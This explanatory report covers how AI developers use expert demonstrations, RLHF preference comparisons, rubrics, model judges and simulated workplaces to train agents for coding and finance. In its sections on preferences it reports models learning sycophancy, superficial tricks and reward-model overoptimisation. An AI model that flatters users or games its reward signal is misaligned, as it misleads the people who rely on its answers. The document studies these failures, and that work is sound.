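# Training AI agents on expert work: human feedback, contractor data and purpose-built environments for coding and finance

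## What expert training data is and why AI developers buy it

Expert training data is material that professionals produce to teach AI models to do their kind of work. A software engineer might write a worked solution to a programming problem. A banker might say which of two financial analyses is better, or list what a good one must contain. The buyers are mostly companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some hire experts directly, and many also use data vendors, which recruit professionals and sell the data they produce. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models. Vendors told The Verge for its December 2025 report *Feeding the machine* that software engineering was the field in most demand, followed by finance and consulting.

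### What predicting text leaves out

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split an enormous collection of text into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because they all help with prediction.

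It picks up much less about how people do a particular job. For example, junior bankers and research analysts often have to work out what a company is worth and deliver the answer as a spreadsheet. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) quotes one such assignment, given to 24 AI agents. Starting with three years of a company's audited accounts, each agent must project the next five years, link the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, and produce an implied share price that a senior analyst can find easily.

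The method is a discounted cash flow, or DCF. A dollar that arrives in $t$ years counts as $1/(1+r)^t$ dollars today, where $r$ is the discount rate, and the company's value is the sum of its future cash flows discounted this way. If the forecast covers five years, the analyst adds a lump sum for everything later, often the sixth year's cash flow divided by $r-g$, where $g$ is a permanent growth rate. Any finance textbook has the formula, but the analyst must use judgement to choose inputs that suit the company. With $r$ at 9%, moving $g$ from 2% to 3% raises the lump sum by about 18%.

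Text from the web is a poor guide to that sort of choice because it consists largely of finished products. A published report gives the final growth rate, but rarely the two that the analyst tried first or the reviewer's note that led the analyst to drop them. The working files sit on company servers, and companies have reason to keep them there. Brendan Foody, who runs the data vendor Mercor, says in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that businesses do not want to give AI developers the data to automate much of what they do, so the developers hire people who used to work at those businesses. Pretraining also teaches a model to predict text regardless of its quality, so the model becomes more likely to repeat mistakes that many people make.

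Post-training is all the training a model undergoes after this stage, and it relies on two basic methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects tasks with good worked solutions and continues the same next-token training on them, which makes the model more likely to produce similar solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at tasks, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another model, scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method doesn't require worked solutions, but it does require a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

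The choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning depends partly on which method's inputs are easier to get. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, explain that fine-tuning can use a single good attempt at a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task with different scores, because the model learns from the differences between them. Many projects use both methods. In *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on about 3,000 examples of office work with spreadsheets, slides and documents, then ran reinforcement learning on 1,000 other tasks. The fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to inspect files and operate its tools, and the reinforcement learning to teach it to recover from errors and meet more of each task's requirements.

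Both methods need training material, little of which already exists. Pretraining could draw on the entire internet, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, but there is no comparable stock of practice tasks, so developers or their suppliers must build most of them from scratch.

### Four things a banker can make

The most direct way for a banker to teach a model the valuation is to do it. The banker builds the workbook, and the developer keeps the file, or a record of every step that led to it, as a demonstration, a worked solution that the model learns to imitate through supervised fine-tuning. A model can also attempt the valuation and have a person check it. People in the industry call an attempt that passes the check a "gold trajectory". A demonstration is detailed, but a full valuation can take hours and shows only one of many ways to solve the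 problem.

Experts can usually judge a model's work more quickly than they can do the work themselves. Suppose a model has produced two valuations of the same company. One looks polished, but its share price doesn't change when a banker changes the growth rate, because the model typed in numbers where formulas belong. The other looks plain but recalculates correctly, so the banker picks it. That choice is a preference comparison. With many thousands of them, a developer can train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the scores for reinforcement learning. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it gave ChatGPT its conversational fluency. The comparisons don't record the banker's reasons, so the reward model may learn to reward the formulas, the layout or something as irrelevant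 as length.

A rubric records the reasons behind an expert's judgment. It is a list of separately checkable criteria for one task's output, usually written by an expert, and works much like an exam's marking scheme. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, contains typical examples. One criterion requires a section of the workbook that checks the results against intuition, comparable companies or outside estimates. For a valuation, this means checking the implied multiples, such as the price-to-earnings ratio that follows from the answer. Another criterion requires a section of key ratios. The banker in this example might add that the balance sheet must balance in every forecast year. Another model can then apply the rubric to thousands of attempts without the banker's involvement.

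A rubric alone still leaves the model with a tidy question and all the right inputs attached, whereas a junior banker has to collect the accounts from one folder, last month's assumptions from an email thread, and the market data from a separate program. An environment reproduces that setting in software, with files, applications and tools whose state changes as the model acts. Barber and Denain describe clones of Excel and of the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. A task inside an environment consists of a prompt, a starting state and a grader.

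*BankerToolBench* (2026) combines these parts in a set of 100 tasks modelled on junior bankers' work, including discounted cash flow workbooks. Investment bankers write each request as they would receive it on the job, supply the files and define the rubric. The agent then works with those files and a set of data tools, and an automatic verifier scores what it delivers. The work is often divided similarly outside such tests. Kourabi and Patel write that software engineers build the environment, while people from the profession describe the workflow and specify how to grade it. An environment can also produce demonstrations, since a developer can save the attempts that scored well and fine-tune a model on them.

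### From crowd labels to simulated companies

Before hiring experts such as bankers, AI developers relied on crowds of low-paid workers. The big datasets that proved machine learning's worth in the early 2010s depended on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of people labelled pictures of dogs and cats for pennies. Makers of self-driving cars later had crowds draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Dzieza (2023) described one of these annotators, a graduate in Nairobi who took the job a few months after college. In a Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody dates the crowd period for language models from 2020. Workers wrote sample inputs and outputs, or chose which of a few responses they preferred. In *Sweatshop data is over*, an essay from the vendor Mechanize, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) explain that such labour,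 often paid a few dollars an hour, was good enough because the models were simple and teaching them the basics quickly made them useful.

Feedback from people without specialist training stopped being good enough as chatbots' answers improved. Almost anyone can say which of two replies is more polite, but it takes medical training to say whether medical advice is sound. Developers also wanted chatbots that could program. Early in 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known data vendor, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the industry began turning to credentialed professionals at about the same time. Foody sells expert labour, so he has a commercial interest in this account, but *Feeding the machine*, which also draws on rival vendors and outside researchers, gives much the same sequence.

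Better-qualified raters solved only part of the problem. Models trained on preferences picked up superficial tricks, such as telling users that they had made an excellent point, and when experts did the rating, the answers often only sounded more expert. Models that passed accountancy exams still chose the wrong cells in spreadsheets. Progress was better in mathematics and programming, where OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, the first well-known "reasoning" models, improved through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Code that runs may still be badly written, but checking whether it runs gives training a definite target. No such test exists for a valuation or a legal brief, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics as a substitute, hoping that reinforcement learning would improve models in finance and law as it had in programming.

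In 2025 the demand spread to environments. Foody says the main obstacle to useful models had become their handling of tools and of the context around a project, so training had to include both. The earlier "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports, could practise with little more than a search engine, but an office agent needs something like Salesforce or Microsoft 365. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing assistant. Besiroglu and colleagues argued that coding tools rewarded mainly for passing simple tests fell well short of what it takes to build and maintain complex software. The move into ordinary office work was new, although researchers had trained software agents in physics simulators years before, and coding problems with automatic tests already counted as environments.

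A copy of a single application leaves out much of what makes the work hard, such as noticing that a later email overrides an earlier one. The simulated companies of 2026 were made to include such difficulties. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, February 2026) presents a simulated customer support organisation from the vendor Surge AI, with over 2,500 entities of 14 types and 23 tools for working with them. In finance, the start-up Halluminate had agents mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that, across the wider set of tasks, agents left out required changes or relied on information that later messages had replaced. Shao also cites a February 2026 statement by Scale AI that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved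 reinforcement learning environments.

The older products still sell. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, says the successive kinds of data are nearly complementary and that demand is "always increasing". But the human share of the work may be shrinking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes AI agents that generate the files and fill the databases for thousands of simulated workplaces. Foody agrees that models can do much of this, but says people must write most of the tasks and rubrics. He argues that a model listing its own mistakes might get half of them right and half wrong, which is too noisy to train on. This is again a vendor's view, and Xiaomi's pipeline generates the tasks as well as the files.

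The method's cost depends directly on how much work people must still do. If every profession needs its own experts, rubrics and simulated offices, and more demanding ones each time the models improve, the cost could limit how far developers take the method. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if developers were right about where their technology was heading, the need for human data would fall as performance rose. As of late 2025, however, developers were spending more on human data than ever.

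The other open question is whether the method can extend from coding and finance to other professions. Code can be tested, and the sums in a valuation can at least be checked for agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be to build an environment for each occupation's tasks. Its scoring instructions treat even subjective work as trainable if someone can break it down into criteria that a grader can verify. Nobody has yet shown how much of law, medicine or management can be broken down this way, or how many experts it would take.

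## Demonstrations and preference comparisons

Even before developers paid bankers to write rubrics, they needed a way to train models on work that no program could check. A person can usually write a good answer for such work, or at least say which of several answers is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used both written answers and comparisons to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large text predictor. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and their three-step method became the standard outline of RLHF.

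### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. It picked people who did well on a screening test of their ability to spot harmful text and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Most prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the models, who asked for things such as a story or a list of ideas.

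First, the contractors wrote demonstrations. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The researchers made 16 passes over this data, although the model began getting worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after the first pass. People still preferred the answers from the longer training, so predicting a contractor's exact words is evidently a different skill from writing an answer that people like.

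The second step used about 33,000 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whose work never entered the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI then used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion weights that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

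Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the quantity to minimise is

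$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the banker's preferred workbook, the plain valuation that recalculates, at 1.5 and the polished one that doesn't at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance of the banker's choice is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. Had the banker chosen the polished workbook, the loss would have been 1.31, and its gradient with respect to the gap would have been 2.7 times as large in magnitude. For the banker's actual choice, widening the gap to 3 would cut the loss to 0.05.

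The third step needs no new human labels. The model answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights to raise the scores. The reward model has seen only answers of the kind the early models wrote, however, and its scores become unreliable for very different ones. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

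$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from the first step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer ten times as probable, its score drops by $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of drift. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

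On new prompts, labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come only from the source text. The labellers were the contractors who had supplied the training data and others from the same vendors, so the preference results partly measure how well InstructGPT fits one group's taste.

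A year later, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best possible solution to the penalised objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r = s + c$, where $s = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $c$ depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share $c$, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With $s_w$ for the winner and $s_l$ for the loser, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

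$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l),$$

which depends only on the language model and its starting copy. The developer can train directly on stored comparisons, with no scoring network and no fresh attempts. On models of up to 6 billion weights, the method did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

### What an expert adds

With either method, the model learns the preferences of the people who compared the answers, and lay people's preferences can be a poor guide on specialist questions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians check a language model's answers to 150 medical questions. The physicians' ratings put 44% of the answers in the low-accuracy group. About 100 lay participants then rated a selection of the answers, unlabelled and mixed with doctors' answers. They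 rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'. Training a reward model on those ratings would do little to make it penalise the errors. Participants in *But it sounded confident*, another study of medical advice from chatbots, were sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios but often agreed with it in others.

Expertise may show more in the reasons for a choice than in the choice itself. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience compared physicians' advice on medicines with a chatbot's. All three levels preferred the physicians in at least 97% of 70 cases, but they differed in how often they found factual errors in the chatbot's answers: 45.7% for beginners, 32.9% for advanced evaluators and 55.7% for experts. Preference comparisons alone would not have captured this difference. The advanced evaluators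 also found fewer errors than the beginners, which complicates hiring by seniority.

On general chatbot prompts, experts and crowd workers disagree often enough to matter for training. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged the same pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Both groups still ranked the six models in the dataset identically, because the differences largely averaged out. A reward model learns from individual verdicts, so it may not benefit from that averaging, though Jha did not train one to test this. The comparison also does not establish that the experts were right, and across the full dataset the two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs.

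Crowd workers are sometimes good enough. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found that an expert agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 88.3% of 120 items. Developers who hire professionals may also be paying partly for care, not just expertise. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject specialists, crowd workers and attentive non-experts on the same texts. On easy texts, specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time and attentive non-experts did about as well, while crowd workers agreed much less. On hard texts, agreement among specialists fell to 60%.

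In some fields, experts hold incompatible views of good work. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to mental health prompts, using a shared rubric. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist prioritized safety, another keeping the patient engaged, and the third the patient's culture. The average of their ratings would not represent any real psychiatrist's judgment, and hiring more psychiatrists would only make that average more precise.

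### Why preferences are a crude signal for professional work

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, which is enough to justify a few seconds reading two short chat replies but is little to gain from a day's professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. Comparing two results took another expert over an hour, and pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time.

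Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer judge it by its appearance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such errors among the common faults in preference data: raters mistake length for helpfulness, and they prefer fluent wrong answers. Presentation affects experts too. In *GDPval*, GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy but lost to the human professionals mainly because of formatting. Prompting it to check its work and layout, and to be less wordy, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients do care about layout, but a preference alone doesn't show how much of a loss was due to layout and how much to a wrong number.

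Flattery is a more serious problem, because raters who favour it can reward a model for being wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if raters lean towards agreement, agreeing answers get higher scores on average, and training then makes those answers more common.

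To test this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made the final answer more likely to agree with the user on those questions, and more likely to correct the user on the rest. So optimizing against a reward model can increase flattery on some prompts even if the model scores most prompts correctly. An AI model with this habit, used by a financial analyst, might accept a client's assumption of 6% permanent growth without objecting.

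Even without a bias of this kind, pushing a model too hard towards an imperfect score eventually makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they drew many answers and kept the one the smaller model scored highest, the large model's score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better result at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment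 Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline with direct methods, which have no separate reward model, and correcting for length did not fix it.

Additional comparisons improve a model, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, which would take over 2,000 hours of expert time at *GDPval*'s pace. Their models were small and their prompts general, so the threshold may differ today. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that, beyond that point, the gain a model can make grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the drift the developer allows. If $K$ is large enough, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the logarithm and raises the gain by about 41%.

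The formula closely fitted the results of the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a model with 70 billion weights as the rater. It assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the answers' quality to choose which pairs to compare, so choosing pairs with that knowledge might work better. Still, the formula suggests that buying more expert comparisons of the same kind is an expensive way to improve a model.

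### Better raters, AI help and finer feedback

One response is to hire better raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons, requiring relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. Reward models trained on them scored about 10 percentage points higher on two standard tests than the best earlier reward models. The gain can't be credited to expertise alone, because the new data also had more varied prompts and four times as many comparisons as NVIDIA's previous set. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among the annotators, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each item and dropping items with large splits.

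Choosing raters for consistency can also change what a model learns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. High pay doesn't guarantee agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour and still reported that getting them to agree was a significant challenge.

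Another response is to give raters help from AI. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement between models to pick the cases that experts should label and explain. The experts didn't see the models' answers, so those answers couldn't sway them. A language model then used the explanations to revise the labelling instructions. Specialists' agreement fell sharply on the hard texts, which the researchers had identified by the models' disagreement, and this supports choosing cases that way. Replacing the experts with models is riskier. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found a notable gap between models and human experts in finance, law and biomedicine. NVIDIA let its annotators search the web but banned them from using language models.

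The most direct way to address the one-bit problem is to collect more than a verdict. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had people write comments on a model's answer, had the model produce several revisions, and fine-tuned it on the revision that best followed the comments. This method requires a model that can act on criticism. In a simple test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smaller versions at most 8.7%. Today's models follow comments far better, but each comment still applies to only one answer. A rubric, the subject of the next section, covers every attempt at the task.

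### What developers still use them for

Many demonstrations now come from models. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Mercor's Brendan Foody describes reinforcement learning with automatic graders as a bet on synthetic data, since the model learns from its own scored attempts instead of human-written solutions. Barber and Denain report that developers reuse successful rollouts in "midtraining", an intermediate stage of training. One of their interviewees saw fine-tuning growing especially for work in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

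Imitation remains practical where good solutions are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. It is also simpler to run. One founder of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than in reinforcement learning, because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build and it is "easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix". This is one supplier's impression, and another founder said it would be hard to know how customers divide their use of environments between the two methods.

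Preference comparisons are still useful where quality is partly a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and creativity are hard for a program to verify. The tone of an email to a client is also hard to verify, even when every figure in it can be checked.

A newer use of preference data is testing automatic graders. Foody says Mercor sometimes checks whether a grader's scores put attempts in the same order that people would. OpenAI ran a similar check for *GDPval* and found that its automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Such figures may not reveal what kind of mistakes a grader makes. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and a model judged the same answers, and their agreement was substantial, at 0.649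 on a scale that corrects for chance. But the experts tended to focus on clinically relevant errors, while the model relied more on surface similarity to the reference answer.

Jha tested three model judges, and all three agreed more with crowd workers than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer that checks its judge against crowd labels could therefore approve one that professionals would trust less.

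## How a rubric turns expert judgement into an automatic score

A banker who compares two valuations has to decide what matters and check both workbooks for it, then repeat both steps for the next pair. With a rubric, the banker writes a single list of what matters, and a model called the judge checks every later attempt against it.

A reference answer, a single worked solution that a grader compares with each attempt, also needs to be written only once, but it doesn't show which differences matter. A valuation that uses a slightly different growth rate may be just as good, while one that differs only by a minus sign may be worthless. A unit test, the usual check on code, runs part of a program and compares the result with the one the programmer specified. It is exact, but someone must be able to express the requirement as code. Rubric criteria are ordinary sentences, so they can cover requirements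 such as whether a memo explains its conclusion, though a judge can misread them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a right-or-wrong check as a rubric with a single criterion.

### How experts write the criteria

An expert writing a rubric has to anticipate answers that don't exist yet. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Mercor's Brendan Foody gives the example of a slide deck, where the expert has to imagine perhaps ten different acceptable decks and dozens of mistakes a model could make. The criteria must pass the acceptable decks and catch the mistakes.

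*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor built a benchmark of 200 tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and primary care. Mercor recruited 76 experts, who listed the most common tasks in their jobs, wrote prompts based on them and gathered the source documents. Each task would take an expert between one and eight hours. Once a reviewer had approved the prompt, the expert wrote the rubric, which was also reviewed. The average rubric has 29 criteria, with about 20 in banking and 36 in medicine, where experts often cite precise clinical guidelines.

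One legal example concerns the heir of a musician whose contract called her albums "works made for hire", a category in which the employer or commissioning party owns the copyright. The rubric has 22 criteria. Some cover form, such as a 1,500-word limit. Others cover each step of the legal argument: the musician was an independent contractor, sound recordings aren't on the statute's list of works that a contractor can make for hire, and so the copyright first belonged to her. The expert evidently foresaw that a model might accept the contract's label as correct.

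*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a Scale AI benchmark for which 182 professionals wrote 1,100 law and finance questions and 19,356 grading criteria. Each criterion must test one thing, contain all the information needed to grade it, and be one that most readers would mark the same way. Criteria must not overlap, or one mistake would be penalised twice. The expert then gives each criterion one of six levels of importance and a weight between −10 and +10. Negative weights are for things that a good answer should leave out, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the tax code.

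A second expert usually checks a rubric's criteria. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria that Akyürek and colleagues collected. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a second clinician reviewed each medical rubric for missing criteria and badly chosen weights. Fennelly and colleagues note that adding criteria makes the score finer but can encourage needlessly long answers.

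### Two scores for the same attempt

Suppose a task asks for the return on a leveraged buyout, in which a fund buys a company partly with borrowed money. The fund pays $500 million, of which $200 million is its own money, called equity, and $300 million is debt. After five years it sells the company for $700 million, with $180 million of debt left to repay. That leaves $520 million for the fund, or 2.6 times its money. The annual return is the rate at which 200 grows to 520 in five years:

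$$\left(\frac{520}{200}\right)^{1/5}-1 = 21.1\%.$$

An agent subtracts the opening debt of 300 instead of the remaining 180. It reports proceeds of 400, a multiple of 2.0 and an annual return of 14.9%. A simple rubric, with all five criteria weighted equally, would grade it like this:

| Criterion | Agent's answer | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that the fund invests $200 million of equity | $200 million | Yes |
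| Uses the sale price of $700 million | $700 million | Yes |
| States that the fund receives $520 million from the sale | $400 million | No |
| Compounds the return over five years | Compounds over five years | Yes |
| Reports an annual return of 21.1% | 14.9% | No |

For training, the usual score is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt meets. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

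$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The score here is 3/5, or 0.6. If a rubric has negative weights, developers can leave them out of the denominator, so that an answer that earns all the positive points and none of the negative ones scores 1.

The other, all-or-nothing score counts an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion. The agent fails by that standard, and a client would probably agree, because a fund that needs 20% a year and relied on the agent's answer would turn down a deal that clears the target.

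Training tends to use the share of criteria met as the score, because reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts. If a model makes sixteen attempts at a task and none is perfect, all-or-nothing scoring gives them all zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. Scoring by share ranks an attempt that gets only the debt wrong above one that gets everything wrong. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) attributes much of the value of expert rubrics to this level of detail, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, but reports results by the stricter all-or-nothing measure. The strongest models fully passed at most 40.4% of the paper's tasks and about 31% of the tasks in Corecraft, Surge AI's simulated support organisation.

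The two scores can differ widely. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, will meet all of them in only 36% of attempts. The best model on APEX, GPT-5, scored 64.2%, but that is the average share of criteria it met, not the share of tasks it completed.

The share also depends on choices that have little to do with the agent. Both failures in the buyout come from one mistake. Adding a sixth criterion for the multiple of 2.6 would lower the reward to 0.5 without any new error. Such double penalties are hard to avoid in a chain of calculations. Weighting the criteria changes the reward more. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. If the annual return is critical, the proceeds major and the rest of the original five criteria minor, the same answer earns 3/11, or 0.27.

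### How far judges agree with experts

All of this assumes that the judge marks each criterion as the expert would. For APEX, Fennelly and colleagues used a panel of three models, which marked each criterion separately and decided by majority vote. They compared the panel's verdicts with 5,818 marks that experts had given one model's answers. The panel agreed with the experts 89% of the time overall, with 94.5% agreement in consulting, 88.0% in banking, 85.7% in medicine and 84.3% in law. A single judge did almost as well, at about 88%. Nobody had reviewed the experts' marks, so some of the disagreement may come from the experts' mistakes.

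An AI judge's percentage agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree with each other. Akyürek and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on 101 tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between experts was 0.59. Kappa with the experts was about 0.60 for the best judges and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three tested.

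Most of the medical evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 physician-written criteria. Physicians also graded a large sample of answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The standard measure is macro F1, which averages how well a judge recognises "met" and "not met", penalising both missed cases and false alarms. Coin-flipping would score about 0.5 if the two verdicts were equally common. OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a smaller open model and 0.672 for physicians when each is compared with the other physicians.

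A good judge agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert would, but in medicine that is a modest standard. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both marked, and their total scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. On 52 cases that overlapped with the original English data, the judges fell short of even the physicians' level, scoring between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians' 0.728.

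For training, the type of error matters more than the rate, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of attempts while consistent ones get reinforced. Judges do have consistent tendencies. When *MeditronFO* replaced OpenAI's judge with the smaller one, the same model's score rose by 6.9 points on the full benchmark but fell by 6.4 on the shared criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple predictor could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the wording of the rubric, without seeing the answer. Some of this predictability is harmless, since most answers fail a demanding criterion, but the study also attributes some of it to ambiguous wording. Rewording may not help. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but not with people, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that their verdicts are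 right.

### Whether rubric rewards train better models

Training with an imperfect judge might still improve a model more than the alternatives do. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, each with a different reward signal. They tested each version on 1,000 other prompts, using the physicians' rubrics.

| Training signal | Score on new prompts |
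|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

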